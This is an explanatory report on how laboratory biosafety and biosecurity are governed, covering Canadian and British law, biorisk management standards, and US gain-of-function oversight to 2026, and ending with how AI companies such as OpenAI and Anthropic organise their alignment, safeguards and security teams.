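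Canada amended the 2009 act in March 2026. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada strengthens oversight and security* (2026) says the amendments improve security screening, modernize enforcement, and add provisions on remote access to containment facilities. They also lower the threshold for reporting incidents, to prevent underreporting. The number of reports may therefore rise even if laboratories become no more dangerous, which would make Canada's figures harder to compare with its earlier figures or with Britain's.

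The amending law, the *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026), also combines safety and security in the rules for adding toxins to the act's list. The government can list a toxin made by a microbe if it threatens people's health or if there is a reasonable risk that somebody will use it as a biological weapon.

Britain has strengthened coordination within government without merging its laboratory regulators. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*, which covers the two years to June 2025, describes the appointment of a lead minister for biosecurity and an expert unit at the center of government. Their work covers pandemics and other biological threats as well as laboratories. Laboratories still notify the Home Office of listed pathogens under the 2001 act, and NetRegs' *Working with animal pathogens* still names HSE as the inspector of premises licensed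 to handle specified animal diseases.

In February 2026 GAO compared American biosafety and biosecurity documents with those of ten other G20 members, including Britain and Canada. It named Canada, Australia and China as the members whose documents matched most of the extra American precautions for high-risk agents and research. Britain's absence from that group doesn't show that its laboratories are less secure, because GAO measured similarity to American documents and did not judge the strengths of each country's standards or check whether anybody enforced them. GAO also used only public documents, and Cambridge's guidance lists the Home Office's advice on personnel security in laboratories as restricted.

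## Managing both risks inside one laboratory

Outside inspectors visit a laboratory only occasionally, so its own managers have to prevent accidents and thefts from day to day, in the same rooms and with much the same staff. International bodies recommend that managers handle both risks through biorisk management, a single system of assessments, duties and checks.

A laboratory can manage both risks through one system without combining the teams. The World Health Organization and the European standards body both want laboratories to coordinate the two jobs and name the people responsible, but neither tells them to merge their safety and security staff.

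### The main texts

WHO set out the approach in its 2006 guidance, which included ethics as a third component of biorisk management. Ethics covers questions such as whether to publish a dangerous result. WHO set goals rather than detailed rules, and left each laboratory to choose its methods and show that they worked. It wrote that this way of regulating was "proving very successful", but gave no figures.

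In February 2008 the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published CWA 15793, which turned the idea into a list of requirements. Interested parties draft a CWA (CEN Workshop Agreement) by consensus, and it has less standing than an official European standard. For this one, 76 participants from 24 countries and territories took part, and compliance is voluntary. CEN's *Laboratory biorisk management* (2011) reissued the text without technical changes.

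CWA 15793 became the basis for ISO 35001, *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations*, which the International Organization for Standardization published in November 2019. The trade magazine Professional Security described it as the first international standard for a biorisk management system. WHO rewrote its guidance in 2024, adding newer concerns such as gene editing, home laboratories and cyberattacks.

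CEN and ISO both base their systems on the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, which managers already used for product quality and workplace safety. A laboratory plans how to control its risks, carries out the plan, checks the results, and changes whatever isn't working.

### A freezer and a spill

Suppose a university laboratory keeps 200 vials of *Brucella*, the bacterium that infected the worker at Texas A&M, in one freezer. Its managers first ask what would happen if somebody spilled some. Under CWA 15793, they would follow roughly these steps.

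1. Identify the hazards. CEN advises involving the whole work team and consulting past accidents, building plans and written procedures. A technician might mention that people carry open racks of vials across the room, and that a dropped rack could send infectious droplets into the air.
2. Assess the risk. The managers estimate how likely a drop is and how much harm it could do, and decide whether that is acceptable.
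3. Choose controls. CEN lists the options from eliminating the work, through substituting a safer organism, isolating the hazard, engineering and procedures, to protective equipment. The laboratory might destroy the vials it doesn't need, carry the rest in sealed boxes, write a spill procedure and buy goggles.
4. Assign responsibility. The plan names who will make each change, with what money and by when, and says how often somebody will review it.
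5. Check and correct. The laboratory audits its work, holds drills and investigates accidents and near misses. It looks for their causes and fixes them.

The cycle starts again whenever something important changes. CEN's examples include a new pathogen, a significant change to a procedure, and an unplanned change in staffing.

CWA 15793 advises a laboratory to reassess its risks when it adopts a new killing method, and to have data showing that the method works under its own conditions. A laboratory that followed this advice closely might have avoided CDC's 2014 anthrax accident, which began with a borrowed killing method. The advice was six years old by then, but it appears in explanatory notes, which CEN states are not requirements.

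### The same freezer and a thief

The theft assessment starts with the people who might target the laboratory. WHO's 2024 guidance tells assessors to consider who these people might be, what tactics they might use and which weaknesses they could exploit. Scientists may know little about local criminals or extremists, so in 2006 WHO wanted police and intelligence services to contribute a local threat assessment.

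In this laboratory, the assessors might worry about a burglar who takes a whole box or a hacker who reads the inventory. An insider is harder to guard against, because he could thaw a vial, remove a drop and put the vial back.

The risk of theft is also harder to estimate than the risk of a spill. Suppose that spills infect one person every five years on average, or 0.2 people a year, and that a theft would lead to an attack that infects 1,000 people. If the chance of such a theft is 1 in 1,000 each year, theft causes an average of one infection a year, five times as many as spills. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, theft causes 0.01 infections a year, a twentieth as many as spills. The laboratory could estimate the spill rate from its own records, but it has no good way to tell which figure for theft is closer to the truth.

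WHO's 2024 guidance allows assessors to set likelihood aside for biosecurity and look mainly at consequences. This is sensible when deciding which freezers need extra locks, but it is a poor way to divide a budget between safety and security, because the worst imaginable theft will nearly always look worse than the worst spill.

WHO also links the two assessments formally. If either one shows that the laboratory holds material or is doing research that could cause serious harm, the laboratory should carry out or review the other. The people who assess the risk of theft therefore have to share their findings with the people who assess the risk of accidents.

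Many of the resulting controls serve both purposes.

| Control | Against a spill | Against theft |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting access | Keeps out people who don't know the procedures | Leaves fewer people able to take a vial |
| Training | Teaches staff to clean up and call for help | Teaches staff to report a lost pass or an odd request |
| Inventory | Shows what was in a broken vial | Shows that a vial is missing |
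| Keeping fewer vials | Leaves less to spill | Leaves less to steal |
| Two people removing each vial | Catches mistakes | Makes it harder for an insider to act alone |
| Backup generator | Keeps safety cabinets and ventilation running | Keeps alarms and electronic locks working |

WHO recommends that two employees remove material from the inventory together because this reduces errors. It also helps protect against insiders, though two friends might not watch each other carefully.

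The inventory would not reveal a missing drop. WHO accepts that laboratories generally can't know the exact quantity they hold, and recommends tracking containers instead. In its 2006 guidance, WHO also thought that good records could have helped clear some laboratories and suspects after the anthrax letters, even though biosecurity measures might not have stopped the letters themselves. Such records might have helped Steven Hatfill, whom investigators wrongly pursued for years.

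Even a control that serves both safety and security may need to work differently for each. For safety, anyone who might have to deal with a broken vial should be able to look up its contents, but for security, WHO wants laboratories to store the inventory of their most dangerous material separately and show it to only a few selected people. The university could meet both needs by making sure one of those people is always on call.

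### When the controls conflict

Signs, locks and incident reports cause more trouble, because what helps with a spill may help a thief.

As WHO recommends, the laboratory's door sign gives a name and telephone number but doesn't mention *Brucella*. Omitting the pathogen keeps information from thieves, but also from firefighters. WHO addressed this in its 2006 guidance by recommending that laboratories handling dangerous pathogens make sure local emergency responders know the site's hazards and procedures beforehand, and include those responders in regular drills. The firefighters who respond may not have had this training, so the telephone number still matters.

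Locked doors can trap staff or delay rescuers. CEN recommends emergency plans that allow people to override access controls, and escape routes that don't lead through more dangerous or more secure areas. WHO adds that the laboratory must keep track of its material even while rescuers are inside. At the university, a fire alarm could unlock the door to the room but leave the freezer locked, in case a thief set off the alarm on purpose. Staff could count the vials afterward.

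Incident reports are the hardest to deal with. Suppose somebody spills a vial and the investigation finds that the freezer's lock has been broken for a month. Other laboratories could learn from the spill, and the university's staff need to know about the lock. But a detailed public report would also show thieves where to find an unsecured freezer.

CEN recommends that organizations avoid a "blame culture" and protect workers who report accidents. It also recommends reviewing documents before release, so that nobody accidentally publishes details such as a particular freezer's location. WHO's 2024 guidance acknowledges that some incidents may be too sensitive to publish, even when others could learn from them. A reasonable compromise would be to publish how a spill happened but keep its location and any broken lock confidential, at least until the lock is repaired.

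WHO also mentions emergencies in which a laboratory must choose between site security and containment. For instance, an intruder alarm might go off just after a spill, when sending guards into the room could expose them to bacteria. WHO gives no general rule for such cases, but tells laboratories to set priorities according to risk, consider alternatives, and plan and coordinate the response. In a brief note, CEN asks laboratories to coordinate biosafety and biosecurity to "manage and minimize conflicting priorities".

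This guidance is thin, but an international document probably couldn't do much better, because whether guards should enter a contaminated room depends on the pathogen, the intruder and the guards' equipment. CEN requires the laboratory's policy to put biorisk management ahead of operational demands unrelated to health and safety, so a research deadline shouldn't take priority over it. But CEN doesn't rank biosafety and biosecurity against each other.

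Someone therefore needs the authority to decide. WHO's 2006 guidance makes the laboratory director ultimately responsible for preventing both kinds of failure. CWA 15793 gives that responsibility to top management, which must also name a senior manager to oversee the whole system.

### One system and several jobs

CWA 15793 requires a committee and an advisor in addition to the senior manager. The committee reviews biorisk issues independently. The advisor, often the existing biosafety officer, offers expertise on both biosafety and biosecurity, reports to the senior manager and can stop work. The advisor must be independent of the people running the research. The laboratory must also designate managers for science, facilities and security, and one for animals if it keeps any.

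The agreement lists security as a separate job. In the notes, CEN expects the security manager to know laboratory security in depth, contribute to risk assessments, and liaise with colleagues such as the biorisk advisor. In a small organization, one person may hold several of these roles. A large university could have separate safety and security offices and still comply.

The agreement requires the advisor to report to the responsible senior manager, but its clause on the security manager names no superior and gives no power to stop work. At many universities, the security manager might belong to a campus police force that reports to someone else. The senior manager who oversees biorisk would then have to persuade the security manager's boss before changing the lock on a freezer.

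ISO 35001's chapter on roles has headings for top management, senior management, a committee, an advisor and scientific management, but none for a security manager. The standard covers physical security later, as part of the laboratory's operations. ISO describes the standard as a framework that organizations of any size can fit into their existing governance.

Under WHO's 2024 guidance, an institution may separate biosafety from biosecurity by adding a biosecurity officer and a biosecurity committee to the usual single officer and committee, depending on its size and work. WHO considers good communication between the biosafety and biosecurity staff and committees necessary because their controls overlap. Combining the jobs has drawbacks too. In 2006 WHO called adding biosecurity to a biosafety committee's work "a major change and an additional responsibility".

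Another reason not to merge everything is that the two assessments need different people. CEN wants the whole team to help identify hazards, because the technician who carries the racks knows things the director doesn't. For a theft assessment, WHO wants a small group whose members have signed confidentiality declarations, with as little overlap as possible with the people doing high-consequence research. One of those researchers could be the insider, and discussing weaknesses in the freezer's security at every safety meeting could show a potential thief how to get in.

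The biosafety and biosecurity groups could sensibly share the list of pathogens, the access rules and any proposed change that affects both risks, while limiting the detailed theft scenarios to a few people. At least one person needs to sit in both groups to catch conflicts between safety and security measures, such as a new security door that blocks the route to the emergency shower.

### Do these systems work?

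There is some evidence that institutions have taken up the standards. Singapore Standards' *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (2021) adopted ISO 35001 unchanged as a national standard. In a master's thesis at Emory University, *Development of a tool to perform systematic gap analysis of Biosafety program*, Rengarajan (2010) built a tool for comparing a laboratory's biosafety program with CWA 15793. Neither source shows how many laboratories follow the standards day to day.

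Progress may have been slow. ISO's *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations*, a supplement to ISO 35001, calls biorisk management systems "relatively new to laboratories" and says guidance on using them is "seriously needed". ISO was explaining why it had written the guidance, so it had a reason to stress the need.

None of these documents measures whether laboratories that adopt a biorisk system have fewer accidents or thefts. A laboratory can ask an independent body to certify that it complies with CWA 15793. But a certificate is at best indirect evidence of safety, because staff can follow a faulty protocol correctly, as they apparently did at Dugway.

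Comparing accident reports from before and after adoption could also mislead, because a good system encourages people to report accidents. Suppose a laboratory has ten accidents a year and staff report 40% of them. It adopts a biorisk system, accidents fall to eight, and staff now report 75%. Reports would rise from four to six, and managers might conclude that the system had made things worse. A fair test would need a measure that doesn't depend on reporting, such as regular blood tests for infection.

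## Oversight of gain-of-function research, 2011 to 2026

Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or enhanced properties. A single experiment can create both a biosafety risk, because the altered virus may escape from the laboratory, and a biosecurity risk, because somebody else may use the published method to make it.

The US government first oversaw gain-of-function research through several overlapping reviews. A 2024 policy merged two of them, but the government dropped it the day before it was due to take effect. In the summer of 2026, the government issued a ban on funding the most dangerous experiments and a draft that would strengthen ordinary laboratory safety. The ban and the draft are poorly aligned on what laboratories should tell the public.

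### The ferret experiments

In September 2011 scientists announced that they had altered H5N1, a bird flu that rarely passes between people, so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets because they catch and transmit the disease much as people do. *Biosecurity and Dual-Use Research* (Vogel, Ozin and Suk, 2015) says the results raised the possibility of a new, highly lethal airborne virus that could cause a pandemic. Two teams published their papers in 2012, one in *Science* and the other in *Nature*.

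A safety committee considering such an experiment would ask how the virus might get out. It would check whether the air filters work, how staff restrain an infected ferret, and what they do if a glove tears. Good precautions lower the risk, and the risk from that laboratory ends once the team destroys its samples.

A security board would ask who could use the results, including whether a competent stranger could repeat the work from the paper and whether public health officials need the details to recognize a dangerous natural strain. Better air filters would not change either answer. The risk also continues after the project ends, because nobody can take back a published method.

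Publication can also increase the risk of accidents by prompting more laboratories to work with the virus. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape each year. One team working for three years creates a risk of about 0.03%. If its paper prompts ten other teams to do the same, the total rises to about 0.33%. A safety committee that reviews only its own building would count only the first team's risk, and a security board worried about terrorists might not count accidents at all.

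H5N1 researchers voluntarily stopped work during the controversy. They resumed in January 2013, a month before the government released two new sets of rules, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

### Several reviews of one experiment

The dual-use rules focused on misuse. A 2012 policy had federal agencies look for dual-use research of concern in the work they funded, and a 2014 policy gave research institutions a role in the review. The rules applied to a fixed list of agents and to seven kinds of experimental result.

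Accidents returned to the debate in 2014, when CDC made mistakes with anthrax and bird flu. That October the White House paused funding for selected gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS. In 2017 the health department adopted a separate review for proposed research that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. Gillum (2025), in *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences*, describes the accumulated rules as a patchwork that left gaps and made compliance harder.

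A university that wanted to repeat the ferret work in 2018 would have needed approval from its biosafety committee under NIH's 1976 Guidelines and registration to hold H5N1 as a select agent. The work would also have gone through a dual-use review and, if the university wanted funding from the federal health department, the pandemic-pathogen review.

In February 2022 the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to examine the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen policies. The board's slides, NSABB (2023), present the draft report of its two working groups. The board approved 13 recommendations on January 27, 2023, and the last called for an integrated approach to research that raises biosafety and biosecurity concerns, with less duplicate or parallel review.

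The official definition of dual-use research of concern covered results that somebody could "directly misapply". The board also recommended deleting that phrase because it could lead reviewers to overlook serious threats, "whether deliberate or accidental in nature". A reviewer who follows the old definition looks for deliberate misuse and may miss an experiment whose main danger is an accidental leak.

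Seven microbiologists answered the board point by point in *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined* (Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues, 2023). They agreed that the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen reviews duplicated each other, and welcomed a single mechanism. Researchers have an obvious interest in fewer reviews, but the seven also agreed that equally risky research should face equal oversight whoever pays for it, which would mean more reviews for some of their colleagues.

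The microbiologists objected mainly to the scope of the board's proposal, which would extend review to any pathogen if scientists could reasonably anticipate a dangerous result. Lowen and colleagues replied that scientists often can't foresee such results, because they don't fully understand what makes even the best-studied pathogens spread or kill. They also feared that the wording would catch routine work. Some pathogens weaken when grown in the laboratory, so researchers pass them through animals to keep them virulent, and a cautious university might treat that as enhancement. The microbiologists preferred to have local biosafety committees apply clear federal guidance.

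They also argued that publication is too late to prevent misuse. If one journal rejects a paper over security concerns, its author can submit it to another, possibly in another country. This is a good reason to involve security reviewers before the experiment starts, when the safety committee is already examining the plan and can still change it.

### The merged policy of 2024

On May 6, 2024, the White House published the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, a "unified federal oversight framework" that was to replace both the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen policies a year later. It sorted research into tiers by risk. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the policy would subject more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have.

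People on both sides of the debate liked much of it. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of this research, gave it an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) in the New York Times. He marked it down because the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky research it evaluated. Scientists who had warned against impeding useful virus research were also largely optimistic.

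The people who had to carry out the policy were less happy with it. COGR, an association of research universities, said the policy vastly expanded the number of agents and experiments that needed review and placed substantial new burdens on institutions. At a two-day workshop that Gillum and Vogel studied, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers complained of ambiguous language and too little usable federal guidance, although the policy came with an 84-page implementation guide.

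Many institutions prepared anyway by searching their research for projects the policy might cover and rewriting their procedures. Gillum reports that some converted laboratories to high containment. On May 5, 2025, one day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that rescinded it, paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a replacement within 120 days. The order didn't explicitly repeal the 2014 and 2017 policies, so institutions could not be sure which rules still applied.

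That July, NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments, according to Reason (2025). The molecular biologist Richard Ebright, a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, had called the order a "major step". Other critics were disappointed that it didn't ban funding immediately.

A new administration replaced the merged policy before anyone had used it to decide a case, so it gives no evidence on whether one review works better than two.

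### The July 2026 ban

The replacement was due in early September 2025 but appeared almost eleven months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) is dated July 20, and the White House released it on July 28, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026).

It forbids federal funding for research that meets two tests. First, the research must seek, achieve, or run a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, changing which species it infects, making it resist vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct agent. Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The ferret experiments made a virus spread more easily among mammals, so the government would almost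 certainly refuse to fund them now.

The second test covers accidents and misuse together, as the advisory board wanted in 2023. Its examples include the uncontrolled spread of an agent and an "information hazard", meaning harm that comes from knowledge.

A new review covers research that might meet the definition but that the applicants believe they can keep outside it.

1. The researcher states in writing whether the proposal is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research.
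2. If it may be, the researcher and a new "institutional review entity" at the university or company weigh its risks and benefits before applying for money.
3. If a federal agency is considering the proposal, they write a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risk.
4. A single independent review body, serving all the federal agencies, makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The agency then decides.
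5. If the project goes ahead, the institutional entity checks it at least once a year. A researcher who finds that the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The risk plan in step 3 must change the experiment so that it doesn't produce a forbidden result. In ordinary biosafety, a team that wants to do something more dangerous moves to a stricter laboratory, but here no level of containment makes a forbidden experiment eligible for funding. That makes sense if the main worry is the published method, which containment doesn't affect. It is harder to justify for an experiment whose only serious danger is a leak.

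The policy says the government should not support dangerous gain-of-function research in any circumstance, but a footnote says reviewers should weigh the research's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against the harm. The footnote doesn't say whether a large enough benefit would mean an experiment no longer counts as dangerous gain-of-function research.

The institutional review entity must have at least five members with enough expertise in the life sciences to judge the research. The policy encourages but does not require institutions to include members of the local community and of the biosafety committee. It does not require a security specialist, even though the entity must help write plans that cover cybersecurity, laboratory access and the release of information. A university could comply by appointing five virologists who rarely speak to the biosafety officer or the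 head of security.

The federal review body is much broader, with fields that include biosafety, biosecurity, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics, and intelligence agencies can contribute information. But it will mostly see projects that researchers, institutions or funding agencies have flagged. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements declaring that a project raises no concern, which gives it some chance of catching what a narrow local group missed.

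### NIH's August draft

Three weeks later NIH proposed to replace its 1976 Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would have biosafety committees oversee nearly all laboratory biohazards that threaten human health, including natural microbes and toxins, rather than just genetically modified material. A researcher growing an unmodified virus from a patient's blood would need the committee's approval, which the old Guidelines might not have required. Like the Guidelines, the draft would cover work that NIH doesn't fund if the institution receives any NIH money.

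To free up time for the extra work, the draft would let one member or a small group approve some lower-risk projects without a full committee meeting. But research on some new or unclassified agents would need approval from both the committee and NIH.

The larger proposed change concerns accident reports. NIH currently releases incident reports under the Freedom of Information Act. According to a comparison table from NIH (2026), institutions would have to post every report on a public website, including those on minor incidents that they need not report to NIH. According to the CITI Program, which trains research staff, institutions would notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as they knew about them, send a full report within 30 days, and keep the final version online for at least five years.

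NIH (2026) has also drafted the form that institutions would fill in. One of its categories is the loss of biohazardous material, and institutions would state whether they have told law enforcement. They would therefore use the safety form to report a missing vial, which a biosafety office and a biosecurity office might each leave to the other. The draft does not specify who would investigate a possible theft.

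NIH seems aware that publicity could discourage reporting. The draft would set up a national center to collect confidential, voluntary reports of near misses, and NIH promises not to use these to punish anyone if nothing escaped and nobody was infected. Butler's colleagues might have wanted something close to this, but the protection does not cover serious accidents. The public reports would also name the scientist in charge of the research, though not the person who had the accident. Lowen and colleagues warned in 2023 that openness about pathogen research needed to be balanced against the risk of attacks on scientists.

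### One accident under both texts

Suppose a university studies how a bird flu virus becomes resistant to a drug. The independent review body recommends the project on the condition that the team keeps certain mutations confidential. A researcher then tears a glove in the biosafety level 3 laboratory and may have been exposed.

The local biosafety committee approved the containment for this project, and the local review entity checks the risk plan. Both would have read much the same proposal. If the accident also revealed that the virus had changed unexpectedly, the university might have to send two 24-hour notices, one about the exposure and one about the virus, possibly both to NIH.

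The disagreement over publicity is more serious than that duplication, which is annoying but manageable. NIH's form has fields for the agent's full name and a description of the strain, and the university must post the report. Under the U.S. Government's July policy, institutions are to avoid releasing information that compromises national security or "the safety and security of life sciences research".

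NIH's draft would allow the university to black out specific information whose disclosure would "directly compromise institutional or national security". The July policy's wording is broader. A list of mutations might help a skilled attacker only slightly, and only in combination with other papers. The university could conclude that it must withhold the list under the July policy but publish it under NIH's draft.

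NIH's redaction rules limit the conflict between disclosing accidents and protecting security. NIH tells institutions to leave out building names and room numbers, so a report need not show a thief where pathogens are kept. It also bars them from redacting widely available facts, such as the names of select agents in published research. Hiding those facts would give little protection, although a report that names an agent and describes faulty equipment could still help a thief.

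The issue extends beyond accident reports to meeting minutes, which biosafety committees have had to post since June 2025. NIH's *Draft IBC Meeting Minutes Template* (2026) says the minutes should summarize the proposed research, so sensitive details could appear online before the experiment begins. By contrast, the July policy tells institutions to protect sensitive information that members of the review entity see, for instance through nondisclosure agreements.

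This makes it harder to avoid the duplication by having one committee do both jobs. The July policy doesn't bar a biosafety committee from serving as the review entity if its members are qualified. But the combined committee would need to keep part of its discussion private while publishing minutes of the rest. Two committees that share several members might be simpler.

NIH wants institutions to put their criteria for redaction in the biosafety committee's procedures, which leaves a safety committee to judge what should be withheld for security reasons. It would be better for the review entity to mark the sensitive details in advance, in the risk plan. NIH could accept that marking as grounds for withholding them from the public and still receive the full report itself.

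### Work that neither text covers

The July policy follows federal research money, and NIH's draft follows NIH money. Their reach differs as a result.

| Laboratory | July policy | NIH's August draft |
|---|---|---|
| University with NIH grants | No federal money for banned research; must set up a review entity | Covers its biohazard research, whoever pays |
| University whose only federal research money comes from the Defense Department | The same | Doesn't apply |
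| Company with no federal money | Encouraged to adopt equivalent procedures | Doesn't apply |

The July policy contradicts itself on which institutions need a review entity. One section requires a review entity only at institutions whose federally funded research could be dangerous gain-of-function research, while another requires it at every institution with federal life-science funding.

A university may also be able to carry out a banned experiment with private money, because the prohibition applies to federal funding. The July policy requires the university to look for such research and report it each year to its main federal funder, and "strongly" encourages the university to have plans for stopping it. If the university also had NIH grants, the August draft would at least require its biosafety committee to examine the containment.

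A private company without federal grants could repeat the ferret experiments without being subject to either text. It would still need to register its H5N1 under the select agent rules. If it used an unlisted virus, it would be in the same position as the hantavirus company of 2009. The government could refuse to fund the company later, but that would be a weak deterrent if the company didn't want federal funding.

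In a footnote to the July policy, the White House acknowledges that stopping all such research would take a new law. The government plans a working group on privately funded work. In 2023, the advisory board had asked for equal oversight regardless of funding, and the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* listed extending oversight to private companies among its recommendations. According to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026), the campaign group Biosafety Now also wants universal rules written into law. The proposed single agency would likewise need a new law to cover privately funded work.

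The July ban also leaves out purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. The ban would apply once somebody proposed to use federal money to produce in the laboratory a dangerous agent designed this way. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor research that combines biology and AI.

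### Supporters and critics

The health department and NIH welcomed the July policy. The best argument for it is that some experiments carry a small chance of a catastrophe so large that no likely benefit could justify the risk. Supporters can also cite the independent review body, although the funding agencies set it up and can reject its advice.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) said the policy defined several categories of research so broadly that shutting them down would weaken the country's response to infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training so that scientists could do the work safely (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Such investment would help prevent accidents, but it would not stop a scientist from publishing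 a method that somebody else misuses.

Even some who want stricter rules dislike the wording. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch's view that agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert who had praised parts of the 2024 policy, thinks the new one is meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

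There is little evidence of that intention, but the policy could easily have that effect. A researcher who fails to recognize and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Lowen and colleagues had already explained why such results are hard to predict. The policy defines "potential" to exclude outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely, which should exempt some routine work. Even so, a careful scientist might skip a useful experiment because its classification is uncertain, and nobody would record that it was skipped.

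### The position in December 2026

The July policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the independent review body. Its deadline for issuing guidance is 120 days in one section and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day deadline, which passed in November. By early December, NIH had apparently published no guidance, and there was no public sign of the review body. The 180-day deadline falls in January 2027, when institutions must also have their review entities in place.

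The projects NIH flagged in 2025 remain paused until it sets its requirements. Some researchers have waited well over a year for a review that may show their work was never dangerous gain-of-function research.

NIH's biosafety policy is still a draft. Comments closed on October 19, and the final version would take effect six months after publication, so even if NIH published it in December, laboratories would follow the old Guidelines until June 2027. NIH asked commenters how the policy should handle "any biosecurity challenges", so it has a chance to resolve the conflict over disclosure before the rules become binding.

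## How AI companies divide alignment, safeguards and security

Legislators and funding agencies set most of the divisions in laboratory oversight, and they have usually taken years to change them. AI companies decide for themselves how to divide alignment, safeguards and security, and can change the arrangement with a memo. OpenAI changed who its safety teams report to in July 2026. By mid-August, the company and the Financial Times publicly disagreed about whether one of those teams still existed.

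The leading companies publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do before building or releasing a dangerous model. These documents describe tests and decisions in detail but reveal little about who manages whom. Most of what outsiders know about reporting lines comes from leaked memos and press statements, and most of that concerns OpenAI.

### OpenAI's teams since 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. That December, the first draft of its Preparedness Framework listed Superalignment, Safety Systems, Security and Policy Research as separate teams. Another team, Preparedness, measured dangerous capabilities and asked the others how to reduce the risks. It reported its findings to a new Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company.

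OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team less than a year after forming it, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. On May 28 the board formed a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's processes, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* (2024). Four directors led the committee, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. CIO Dive reported that the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, alignment science and security would also serve on it.

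That arrangement put the heads of alignment and security on one committee at the top of the company, but it lasted only a few months. In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee an independent arm of the board, led by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The members OpenAI named no longer included Altman or the staff heads, so the committee became more independent of management but no longer brought the heads of alignment and security together as equals.

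OpenAI also divided its work on misuse. In a progress report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described "platform safety" teams that wrote usage policies, monitored how people used the models and acted against abusers. These teams passed what they learned to "upstream" safety teams.

The next big change came in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving. His job had covered model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). According to a memo that Wired obtained, the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her.

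Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which increased the demands on safety. When there is less time for testing, it makes sense to put testers close to the people whose models they test. But the testers' boss then has research goals to meet, which is a weaker form of the problem GAO found when CDC and the Agriculture Department inspected their own laboratories. Stan says this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

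Weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied this, and *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

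In both accounts, different people now lead the work on different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether a team still looks at all of those dangers together. If no team does, Jain may be the most junior person whose job is to compare a biological risk with a cyber risk.

Staff turnover makes the structure harder to follow. Gizmodo reported that in February 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team, an apparent successor to Superalignment, and that the team's former leader resigned in July. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, also left in July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists her among several people who left safety and ethics jobs.

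### Who does what

Anthropic's reporting lines are harder to reconstruct. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 requires a public roadmap of goals under four headings: Security, Alignment, Safeguards and Policy. It doesn't name the teams responsible for those goals or their managers, so the headings may not match departments. The OpenAI column below combines the company's frameworks with what it and the press disclosed in July and August 2026.

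| Work | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Under Glaese, vice president of research and safety | A roadmap heading; the policy names no manager |
| Misuse safeguards | Safety teams under Glaese | A roadmap heading; the policy names no manager |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Subject leaders who report to Jain, who reports to Glaese | "Internal subject matter experts" |
| Security | Has a chief information security officer; the frameworks name no superior | A roadmap heading; the policy names no manager |
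| Release decision | Chief executive or a person he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Oversight | Board and its Safety and Security Committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It lists security measures separately from deployment measures, which limit what users can do with a model. Under the February 2025 version, several internal councils help approve the company's response when a model becomes dangerous enough to require one. Like Anthropic's policy, the framework guides decisions but does not set out how the company is organized.

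### Who can delay a release

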